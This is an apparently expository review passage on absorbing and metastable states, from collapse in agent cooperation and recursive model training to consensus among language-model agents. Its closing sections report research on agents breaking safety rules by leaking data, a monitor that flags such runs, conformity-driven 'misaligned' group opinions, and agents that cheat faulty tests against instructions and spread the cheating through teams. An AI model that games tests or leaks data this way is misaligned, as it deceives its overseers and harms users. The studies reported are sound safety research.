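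Vazquez gives the rate of escape as ε², because both agents have to explore in the same step. At ε = 0.01 this happens about once in 10,000 steps. The runs were at least 100,000 steps long, which means many collapsed pairs probably explored together several times without recovering. An agent's estimate in a collapsed pair has to rise from about 1% to 29%, but each observation changes it by at most about half a percentage point. An agent starting near zero would have to see its partner try about 70 times in a row. The rate of recovery through exploration alone is therefore far below ε².

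#### Changing one agent's policy

Halfway through the collapsed runs, Vazquez gave one agent a new policy that accounted for how its own attempts would raise its partner's estimate. Sixteen of the 45 pairs (35.6%) recovered. Changing both agents' policies did not raise the recovery rate. In further simulations, all collapsed pairs recovered if one agent could commit to a long series of attempts and gave enough weight to future payoffs. Persistence became worthwhile after about 150 steps, however low the estimates had fallen. Pairs that used the new policy from the start never collapsed.

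How often these runs collapse depends on their settings. The reward for the shared task was 0.843, just above the threshold of 0.833 below which cooperation cannot last. Larger groups are more fragile because the shared task requires every member, so one member's withdrawal can set off a collapse. Larger groups are also less likely to recover by chance. For three agents, the probability that all explore in the same step is ε³, or one in a million at ε = 0.01.

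### Generative models trained on their own output

Language models and image generators can lose rare content much as small populations lose rare genes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output and called the resulting decline model collapse. In the simplest version of their theory, each generation sets an item's frequency to its share of a finite sample of the previous generation's output. An item missing from one sample gets a frequency of zero and never appears again. The process is certain to end with only one item, and the probability that a given item is the one left equals its original frequency, just as a neutral gene's probability of fixation does.

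Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that this resampling is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of random drift in genetics. He measures diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. With n samples per generation, expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/n each time, so at n = 1,000 it halves in about 700 generations. Common items can last a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that an item with λ copies in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k), so a word with 1,000 copies has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

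#### Fresh data as re-entry

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that a distribution that would otherwise shrink to a single point keeps fluctuating if each generation draws even a small share of its data from an outside source. Its long-run average then equals the distribution of the source.

A tiny amount of fresh data removes the absorbing states but may preserve little diversity. Gilestro finds that with m real samples per generation and far more generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the source. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%, however large the generated sample is. By the same formula, an average of one real sample every hundred generations would keep only about 2%. One item would then dominate most of the time, and occasionally another would replace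 it.

Keeping rare items takes much more fresh data than keeping overall diversity high. An item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 of them. Ten real samples per generation could therefore keep overall diversity high even though this item is absent from most generations.

Experiments with trained models also show that fresh data helps. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on generated text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. In Gilestro's experiments, an image generator went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations when it was trained only on its own output. It kept producing all thirty when about 10% of the training data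 was real.

#### Does the theory apply to real models?

Trained models do not exactly reproduce the frequencies in their training data. Gilestro found that his sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had not been trained on, which works like mutation and can bring lost items back. His image generator instead favoured common items, so it collapsed faster than the theory predicts. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) argues that image models never truly lose an output, because they can still generate combinations of pixels that were absent from their training data. If so, even a severe collapse would not be strictly absorbing, though the lost images might be extremely unlikely to return.

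*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2025, that attribute the severity of collapse to strong assumptions and predict a weaker effect in realistic training. One such assumption is that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gilestro cites a study in which data accumulated instead, and no collapse occurred even after the share of real data had fallen to a tenth.

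Fresh data can restore lost items only if it still contains them. In Gilestro's simulations, a line of models that used its own collapsed output as the new reference never recovered the lost items, no matter what real data it received afterwards.

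## Telling a zero exit rate from a very small one

In a simple model, the re-entry rate is assumed. For a real system, or a simulation too complicated to analyse, the exit rate has to be estimated from a record that may contain no exits. A single exit would prove that the rate is above zero, but no finite record without exits can prove that it is zero, because a small enough rate would probably have produced the same record.

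### The rule of three

Suppose a state has a constant exit rate r, and observers watch it for a total time T without seeing an exit. The probability of such a record is e^(−rT). By the usual statistical convention, they reject any value of r that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

e^(−rT) = 0.05,

so rT is ln 20, or 2.996. The 95% upper bound on the exit rate is therefore about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. Equivalently, the record fits any mean lifetime longer than about T/3.

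If 100 simulation runs of 1,000 rounds each all stay in the same state, the total time is 100,000 rounds and the upper bound on the exit rate is 0.00003 per round. This result is consistent with an absorbing state, but also with a state that has a mean lifetime of about 33,000 rounds. If the mean lifetime were a million rounds, nine out of ten such sets of runs would end without an exit.

Doctors use the same rule with patients in place of time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper bound on its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging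 that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The upper bound is 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. It would take 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the bound down to 0.15%.

How much a record without exits can establish depends on its length relative to the horizon. The chance of an exit within a horizon H could be as high as 1 − e^(−3H/T). For the 100,000 simulated rounds, this gives:

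| Horizon | Highest chance of an exit that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 3% |
| 10,000 rounds | 26% |
| 100,000 rounds | 95% |

To get the chance below 1%, the total observation time must be about 300 times the horizon.

The rate 3/T is the highest that fits the record, so it is cautious for someone who relies on a good state lasting but optimistic for someone waiting for a bad state to end. Winkler and his co-authors met this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, they put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate put it at about 5%, so the supposedly conservative bound gave the more reassuring result.

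#### When short runs miss an exit

Adding up the time from separate runs assumes that the exit rate is constant. In a metastable state this holds only after the relaxation time, which is one over the spectral gap. If an exit needs a build-up of 2,000 rounds, perhaps because agents revise their expectations slowly, no number of 1,000-round runs will contain one. A few long runs guard against this better than many short ones.

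#### How probable is a rate of zero?

Bayesian statistics can assign a probability to each possible rate, but the result depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Winkler and colleagues found that this dependence is unusually strong when an event has never occurred. For the contrast agent, they compared several priors that are all meant to express ignorance, and the 95% upper limit on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent's record gave 0.11%.

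These priors are continuous, so they give a risk of exactly zero no probability. A prior that allows for an absorbing state has to give zero its own positive probability. Suppose the prior odds are even between a rate of zero and some positive rate r. After a time T without exits, the odds in favour of zero are e^(rT) to 1. With T = 100,000 rounds, they are about 22,000 to 1 if r is 10⁻⁴ but only 1.1 to 1 if r is 10⁻⁶. For rates well below 1/T, the data barely change the prior odds, which have to come from knowledge of how the system works.

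### Evidence from structure

To show that an exit rate is exactly zero, one must list every way out of the state and explain why each is impossible. For example, once a type has died out, copying can't bring it back because no members remain to copy, but immigration, mutation and spontaneous switching must each be ruled out separately. A single possible way out is enough to show that the rate is positive.

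The pairs of agents that stopped cooperating in Vazquez's simulations are an example. None of the 45 pairs recovered without intervention. If each pair spent 50,000 steps in that state, the rule of three would give a lower bound of 750,000 steps on the mean time to recovery, but no upper bound. The recovery rate is still above zero, because the agents kept exploring at random and a long enough run of joint attempts would restore their trust.

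In a model with finitely many states, a computer can find out whether a state has an exit by tracing the transitions with nonzero rates, however small those rates are. Calculating the exit rate numerically is less reliable because standard software works with about 16 significant digits. In a model whose other rates are near 1, rounding errors can hide the difference between an exit rate of 10⁻²⁰ and zero.

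#### Two stuck states in one outage

An October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, involved two stuck states with different mechanisms. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Three copies of a program update these records independently. One copy was running late and overwrote a new set of records with an old one. Another then deleted the old set as outdated, which removed every address for the database in that region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the copies could apply further updates. Operators had to repair it by hand, and the records were complete again after about two and a half hours.

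The database's return led to the other stuck state. A program that manages Amazon's physical servers had so many expired server leases to renew that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue, making it even longer. Engineers cleared the queue by throttling new work and restarting some machines, and all the leases were in place about three hours after the problem began.

Both states lasted for hours and ended after people intervened, so their durations do not distinguish them. AWS identifies what blocked every automatic repair of the address records, so waiting longer would not have helped. The exit rate was zero only for the automation, because operators could still repair the records. For the leases, nothing in the summary rules out a lucky run of fast renewals eventually clearing the queue, although that might have taken far too long.

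### Absorbing states that come from the model

The way researchers run a simulation or record its results can also create an absorbing state. The simplest way is to stop the simulation when it reaches the state, as in some naming games, which end once the language-model agents agree on a name. The time T observed after that is zero, so 3/T sets no limit on the exit rate, and the simulation shows only how long agreement takes to form.

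Treating several states as one can hide exits from them. Suppose a group occasionally switches from one agreed name to another, and a researcher checks every 1,000 rounds whether the group agrees, but not which name it agrees on. If the switches are quick, the researcher will see agreement at nearly every check, and the group can seem never to stop agreeing.

Merging states can also cause the opposite error by hiding a state that has no exit. Suppose half of all failed systems are beyond repair and the rest recover at a rate of 0.1 per year. In the first ten years, 32% of the failed systems recover. A constant rate fitted to that figure predicts that 85% will have recovered after 50 years, but the true share is just under 50%. A falling recovery rate in the data is a sign that the merged group contains states with different recovery rates.

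#### Recording the worst level reached

A state also becomes absorbing if the record keeps only the worst level a system has reached. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, use such a record to predict when AI agents will break a safety rule. These agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as files and email. Each step of a task may look harmless even when the sequence is not. For example, an agent might read customer records, save them to a working file and then email a summary that includes the raw data.

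Their model tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into a risk level. An agent counts as having violated safety if it has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. The researchers ran 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment, mostly with Claude Sonnet, and collected 357 traces, or records of complete runs. The table gives the estimated probability of each move in one step.

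| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

The dashes have different causes. A move from violated to safe is impossible because Dhodapkar and Pishori define "violated" as absorbing, reasoning that a data leak can't be undone. The rules allow a move from safe straight to violated, which would happen if an agent's first risky action were to email a sensitive file. No such move occurred in roughly 600 steps, a number inferred from the width of their confidence intervals. By the rule of three, its probability could be as high as 0.5% per step.

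Since levels never fall and every level has some chance of leading higher, the model predicts that every agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from the definition and the assumption that agents continue indefinitely at the same rates. The authors caution that real agents finish their tasks and stop. The traces averaged about eight steps, whereas the table implies an average of about 14 steps from safe to violated. Adding "task finished" as another absorbing state would remove the certainty. If an agent at the critical level had a 10% chance of finishing at each step, its chance of ever committing a violation would fall from 100% to about 39%.

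#### What the short-term probabilities mean

The probability of a violation within a few steps is more useful. For n steps, it can be read from the nth power of the matrix. An agent at the critical level, for example, avoids a violation for five steps with probability 0.93⁵, so its risk is about 30%. This figure would be the same if agents could return to safety after a violation, because it measures only the chance of a first one.

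Over all tasks, the five-step risk was 46.3% from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level, which seems backwards. This is partly because the model combined different types of task, and mild states were especially common in the riskier types. Separate matrices for each type are easier to interpret.

| Type of task | Traces with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
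| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | below 5% |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | below 5% |

All four types have the same absorbing state, and in the combined model a violation is certain to happen eventually. But the risk of one during a real task differs enormously between types. A monitor based on the separate matrices flagged 36 of the 38 test traces that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before it happened. It also falsely flagged 4 of the 34 safe traces.

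Some of the measured violations may not be real ones, because the labels depend mainly on which tools an agent used and which files it opened. An agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as a violator. The current level also does not fully determine the risk, since adding the previous two levels raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%.

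### Measuring a long-lived software failure

Alvaro and colleagues simulated an overloaded server whose queue was still full 600 seconds after a temporary spike in load. On its own, that run is consistent with a mean recovery time as short as 200 seconds, so they also calculated the recovery time from a Markov model of the server.

The model tracks the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be resent. When the queue is short, few requests time out, so the load stays below capacity and the queue tends to remain short. When the queue is full, most new requests time out. In the main version of the model, up to 20 requests wait to be resent at once, and they return at up to about 1.7 a second. The normal load of 9.5 new requests a second is below the server's capacity of 10, but resent requests can raise the total to about 11.2, so a full queue tends to stay full. Throttling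 the load to 8 new requests a second keeps the total to at most about 9.7, so the queue drains and the server recovers quickly.

The mean recovery time from each state equals the mean wait until the next move plus the mean recovery time afterward, averaged over the states that move could lead to. This gives one equation per state, and solving them together gives the recovery time from a full queue. That time rises sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. At that length a request waits about 7.5 seconds, close to the nine-second timeout, so many requests start to time out.

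These equations become numerically unstable when recovery is very slow, so the researchers also use eigenvalues. They prove that a model with k metastable states, as defined by escape probabilities, has k eigenvalues close to zero. One is exactly zero in every model of this type, and each of the others is approximately one over a mean escape time. The second eigenvalue is close to zero at 9.5 requests per second and clearly larger at 8. It would be exactly zero if neither the empty queue nor the full queue had an exit.

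In a model of two linked servers, the mixing time calculated from the eigenvalues was 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If recovery took that long on average, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing it in a one-day load test. Engineers who relied on the test could easily conclude that the failure was permanent.

The calculated times are only as accurate as the model's rates. The original model did not match detailed simulations until Alvaro and colleagues changed the arrival rate to 9.43 and the timeout to 10.54 seconds. Their proof that a full queue eventually drains does not depend on these exact values.

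#### Disagreement over what to call metastable

Software engineers disagree about how to define a metastable failure. Alvaro and colleagues reject a 2024 definition based on the average distance from an empty queue, because a permanently overloaded server also meets it.

In June 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticised the prevailing approach more broadly for starting from symptoms (slow responses and little useful work) and for equating metastability with overload. They argue that this leaves the cause unexplained, leads to poor remedies and misses failures with other symptoms. In one of their cases, from a large gaming platform, some servers crashed and the others became too busy to send the signals that showed they were working. The cluster manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking took longer than going to sleep, so the remaining servers became overloaded too. The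 number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

They define a metastable failure as a possible course of events in which a group of components never settles, although each would settle if the others behaved well. This is a stricter condition than taking a long time to recover, and nobody could confirm it from a finite log. It also differs from an absorbing state, because a course of events can be possible and still have probability zero, like the walk between street corners that never reaches home or the bar.

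Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose a structural test: list which components affect which others, then look for a cycle in which each can push the next away from its stable state. They prove that such a failure cannot occur without a cycle, but a cycle does not make failure inevitable because the order of events also matters. On the gaming platform, delaying the sleep commands until the replacement servers were awake would break the loop. In a retry storm, the server could answer original requests before repeated ones, which can eliminate the failure without reducing the number of requests clients send.

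## Long-lived consensus and rule-breaking in groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can settle on a shared opinion, word or way of cheating, and researchers have called some of these outcomes absorbing, permanent or irreversible. Most of the experiments measured how a group enters such a state, and few ran long enough to show whether it leaves. Readers usually have to infer from the agents' decision probabilities and the rules of the experiment whether the group can leave.

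### A unanimous group can lose members

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) showed one agent at a time a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. The opinions were arbitrary letters, so neither was better, and the agents had no memory of earlier answers. In a group of N agents, N answers make up one round.

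Let m be the margin of the majority, meaning the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and a large β means that agents almost always join the larger side.

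De Marzo and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- If β is below 1, no majority lasts, and m fluctuates around zero.
- If β is between 1 and about ½ ln N, a majority forms but some agents keep dissenting, and the group becomes unanimous only through a rare fluctuation.
- If β is above about ½ ln N, the group quickly becomes unanimous.

The upper threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The groups ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The largest group that could readily agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

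Each run stopped when the group became unanimous, so the experiment could not record a group leaving consensus, but the fitted curve implies that this can happen. In a unanimous group m is 1, and the next agent picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is above zero for any finite β. At β = 1.5 the probability is 4.7%, so a unanimous group of 50 would typically have a dissenter again within half a round. Even at the threshold of ½ ln N, it is about 1/N, or about one new dissenter per round.

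#### How long the majority lasts

A single dissenter rarely ends a majority, because that agent will probably rejoin it at its next turn. The other opinion can take over only if the group drifts to an even split against the pull of the majority. The number of supporters changes by at most one at a time, so the barrier can be calculated as for a birth-death process. De Marzo and colleagues published no barriers or lifetimes, so the figures below are a new calculation from their curve.

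The number of supporters of the first opinion rises with probability ½(1 − m)P(m) per answer and falls with probability ½(1 + m)(1 − P(m)). The logarithm of the second divided by the first is

ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)] − 2βm.

Let m* be the margin at which the majority settles, which satisfies m* = tanh(βm*). Adding up the logarithms from m* to an even split gives a barrier per agent of

−½ ln(1 − m*²) − ½βm*².

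At β = 1.5, m* is 0.859 and the barrier is 0.115, so the exponential factor in the lifetime is about 300 for 50 agents and 10²⁵ for 500. The Kramers-type formula for two wells multiplies this factor by about 22 rounds, so a group of 50 would keep the same majority for roughly 7,000 rounds on average. During that period, about four agents would typically dissent at any one time, and the group would be unanimous only about 5% of the time.

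| β | Chance that an agent breaks unanimity | Barrier per agent | Exponential factor, 50 agents | Exponential factor, 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 0.007 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 1.2 | 8.3% | 0.024 | 3.3 | 170,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.115 | 300 | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.327 | 12 million | 10⁷¹ |

### Whether larger groups hold on longer

The comparison between 50 and 500 agents assumes that β is the same in both groups. But De Marzo and colleagues found that, for most of their models, β eventually falls as the group grows. If β fell from 1.5 with 50 agents to 1.1 with 500, the exponential factor would drop from 300 to 28, and the larger group would lose its majority sooner. If β fell below 1, there would be no barrier.

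In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models, most of them newer. In GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as group size increased. In DeepSeek, it stayed at about 1.9, which gives 50 agents an exponential factor of over a million. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority so reliably that their fitted β stayed at its maximum. For such models, the fit cannot show whether dissent is rare or impossible.

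Itkin attributes the decline to the difficulty of reading a weak majority from a long list. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the number of supporters on each side, its β no longer fell. But GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion in long lists when that was its only task. De Marzo and colleagues had found the same for their models and concluded that the social framing of the question was responsible. Whatever the cause, adding one sentence to a prompt may greatly change how long a large group's agreement lasts.

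Itkin's results also suggest that barriers calculated from a single β may be too low. Agents always followed a three-to-one majority, whatever the size of the group, while the curve with β = 1.9 predicts that they would do so only 87% of the time. If agents follow strong majorities more reliably than the curve predicts, a large group might keep an existing agreement even if it could not reach one from an even split.

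### Misaligned majorities after the pressure ends

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, mostly in groups of 50. The models had preferences, so the curve needed a bias h:

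P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

They call a group misaligned if it supports the opposite of the position it would reach from an even split. This meaning is narrow, since the position reached from an even split need not be the better one.

In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents that never changed their position joined 50 Gemma agents, which then switched to the position they would normally reject. The Gemma agents still held it at the end of the run, after the stubborn agents had left. On renewable energy, by contrast, the group returned to its original position even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. The researchers also started groups of all nine models with about 95% support for the disfavoured position. The rate equation largely predicted whether that majority would last until the end of the run.

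De Marzo and colleagues describe the first group as "permanently tipped" and write that misaligned states can persist indefinitely. They observed that the state outlasted their runs but did not measure its lifetime. They infer indefinite persistence from the rate equation, but with demographic noise, the same curve gives every misaligned majority a finite lifetime.

That lifetime depends heavily on β and the bias. At β = 1.5, the rate equation allows a misaligned majority if the bias against it is below 0.138. By the same barrier calculation as before, a bias of 0.1 leaves a barrier of only 0.016 per agent. The exponential factor is then about 2 for 50 agents, so the majority would last little longer than it took to settle. At β = 3, the same bias gives a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹. Both cases lie in the region labelled metastable in the paper, which contains more than 60% of the opinion pairs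 for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These percentages therefore do not show how many misaligned majorities would last.

Group size had a different effect than in the 2025 experiments. In three models tested in groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, and the bias tended to weaken. If this pattern holds generally, the lifetime of a misaligned majority grows exponentially with group size.

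#### Slow response or lasting change

The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents gradually. The group's position at a given number depended on whether that number was rising or falling, an effect called hysteresis. At most settings, they gave the group 50 steps to adjust and measured its position over the next 25. If a step is one agent's answer, as elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered only one and a half times on average per setting. Part of the hysteresis could then come from the group responding slowly. This objection applies less to the runs that started from a misaligned majority.

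*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports hysteresis in the spread of a belief. Once every agent had adopted the belief, adoption stayed at 100% while the researchers reduced the share of permanent believers to zero, even though agents could abandon the belief at every step. In the same experiments, no agent adopted the belief without social reinforcement. If the probability of doing so is exactly zero, the state in which nobody holds the belief is absorbing. A finite sample with no such adoptions cannot establish this, because a small positive probability could produce the same result, as the rule of three reflects.

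Other groups recover once the pressure ends. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), researchers replaced six attackers in a group after either 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases, the group's average behaviour was close to normal by the end of 30 recovery rounds. Some agents had not fully recovered, and a test of whether the recovery lasts was inconclusive.

### When researchers call a shared word absorbing

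In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a naming game. Two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers up to five of its most recent games. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory, then sampled the agents' choices from those probabilities.

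Flint and colleagues describe full consensus as an absorbing state. Their derivation shows that this requires an agent whose memory contains only one word to choose that word with probability exactly 1. But the recorded probabilities come from a softmax, which divides each word's score by a temperature (here 0.5), takes the exponential and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so both words have a nonzero probability. The agents in these simulations can therefore leave full consensus, unless rounding turns an extremely small probability into zero.

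The stopping rule made such an exit very hard to observe, because a run ended once 98% of the last 3N games had produced a match, or after 1,000 rounds. With 24 agents, the 98% threshold allows at most one mismatch in 72 games. Consensus here means first reaching this high rate of agreement. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same recorded probabilities and allows up to 100,000 rounds, but it also records only when a group first passes 98%.

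#### When a stray word spreads

The effect of a tiny exit probability depends on what happens after an agent uses the other word. Flint and colleagues calculated an eigenvalue for each consensus, which is negative if small disturbances shrink and positive if they grow. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, the eigenvalues were negative for both words in all eleven pairs, so a group would have to overcome a barrier to leave either consensus.

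For Llama 3.1 70B and the words "man" and "woman", the eigenvalue was −0.252 for consensus on "woman" and 0.255 for consensus on "man". If no agent ever said "woman" after a history containing only "man", consensus on "man" would be absorbing even though it is unstable, like the empty Verhulst population. If agents said "woman" even very rarely, consensus on "man" would last only until one of these stray words spread. A larger group would probably leave that consensus sooner because it would produce stray words more often.

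#### An experiment that did count exits

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) followed groups after they first reached consensus. Agents running the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 repeatedly left consensus, while groups running the 32-billion-parameter version barely changed. Across the 72 matched settings in the main comparison, groups running the larger model lost consensus about 96 percentage points less often.

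The smaller model's groups agreed slightly more strongly when they first reached consensus, so stopping the runs at that point would not have shown that their consensus was less durable.

### Sampling settings that remove an exit

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its sampling settings determine how the software picks one. Lowering the temperature increases the odds in favor of the likelier option. If one opinion is favored over another by 9 to 1 at temperature 1, the odds are 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 59,049 to 1 at temperature 0.2. The less likely option becomes very rare but remains possible. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so every alternative has probability exactly zero.

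Another common setting, top-p, can produce exact zeros. It keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then discards the rest. With top-p at 0.95, an option with a 96% probability is the only one kept. An option with a 10% probability at temperature 1 would survive this cut, but if the software first lowers the temperature to 0.2, its probability falls to 0.002% and top-p discards it.

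De Marzo and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight models at temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.95. These settings could make full agreement absorbing, and a smooth curve fitted to the answers would not show this. For example, at β = 1.5 with no bias, the curve gives the majority opinion a probability of 95.3% in a unanimous group. If a model assigned that probability before truncation, top-p sampling would discard the other opinion and no agent could dissent.

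The cut prevents a unanimous group from losing its unanimity only if it discards the minority opinion for every list the group could produce. The lists differ because each one gives the agents new random names in a new order. Even if dissent appears, it must be able to grow into a new majority to replace the consensus. Otherwise the group only moves from unanimity to near-unanimity.

Flint and colleagues ran their simulations by sampling from the full softmax probabilities of the two words. In experiments with live models, they left settings other than temperature at their defaults, which may exclude low-probability words. To check that the methods agreed, they compared the recorded probabilities for 64 memories with 1,000 live answers to each, and found significant differences for only four. But by the rule of three, a word that never appears in 1,000 answers could still have a probability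 of 0.3%. The comparison therefore supports using the simulations to study how consensus forms, but it cannot show whether a group can leave consensus once it has formed.

If the settings have removed an exit, changing them can restore it. Raising the temperature or switching off the cut would act similarly to exploration in Vazquez's model, and here too the exit might take a very long time to occur.

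### Bankruptcy in a simulated market

The rules of an environment can create an absorbing state whatever probabilities the models assign. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents bet on random outcomes, with the winners sharing the pool. An agent that bets everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet, so it can never recover. This happened even to agents with the same information as a surviving competitor. Qian suggests that a minimum level of wealth, or a rule that agents bet only part of their money, would avoid the problem.

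In another of Qian's experiments, twenty agents chose among 16 positions. One position gave a bonus for good behaviour, and another gave the highest ordinary reward. In eight runs under identical conditions, seven groups ended near the high-reward position and one near the bonus position. Each run lasted 18 rounds, too few to show how long a group would stay near either position. In new runs with a lower reward, all eight groups chose the bonus position. These results show that incentives affect where a group settles, but not whether lowering the reward would move a group that had already settled elsewhere.

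### Cheating that spreads through a team

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents to report any faulty test and not to write code to satisfy particular tests. Agents in teams of 4 or 16 could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked accepted or rejected. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

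The honest state was not absorbing, because 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Much of this cheating was due to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence in another experiment, 4 of 68 agents (6%) with an empty record cheated.

The absence of cheating in some groups of agents does not prove that they could not cheat. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, but 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 did. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its probability of cheating in that situation could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

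#### Could a cheating team become honest again?

Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated and 6% did not, so honest behaviour was still possible. Among those that saw only honest work, 4% cheated. In a separate experiment, a single visible cheat raised the rate to 96%, so a team would probably return to honesty only if every member submitted honest code in the same round.

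A rough calculation, assuming that agents decide independently, suggests that a cheating team would rarely return to honesty. Four agents who are each honest 6% of the time would all be honest in the same round about once in 77,000 rounds. For 16 agents, the wait would be more than 10¹⁹ rounds. A team of four with an honest record would have a 15% chance of a new cheat each round. Cheating would therefore be metastable and honesty short-lived. Vaid's teams worked for only three rounds, which is too few to test this. The estimate would change if the honest answers were concentrated in a few problems, because teams working on those would recover much sooner.

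Warnings can make recovery more likely. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat, 82% of agents still cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat. At that rate, all four members of a team would be honest in about one round in 950. The warning worked much better when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, and only 20% of agents cheated.

#### What the large networks show

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds.

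On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This result shows that a planted cheater does not always start a spread of cheating. It provides no evidence that a group can exit from cheating, because each agent worked on only one problem. The total also fits a separate set of four networks. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, and Vaid counts an agent once per round, so four networks over four rounds give 3,056 submissions, one more than the reported total.

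Agents that moved on to a new problem with an empty record provide better evidence. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The other 30% followed the rule, so seeing a cheat did not make further cheating inevitable.

In another experiment, a new agent worked on the second problem and received only notes from the earlier conversation. The two cheating rates were then much closer, at 39% and 32%. The models' weights were the same throughout, so most of the effect of the earlier cheat came from the conversation itself. About a third of the new agents still cheated.

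## When an AI failure counts as irreversible

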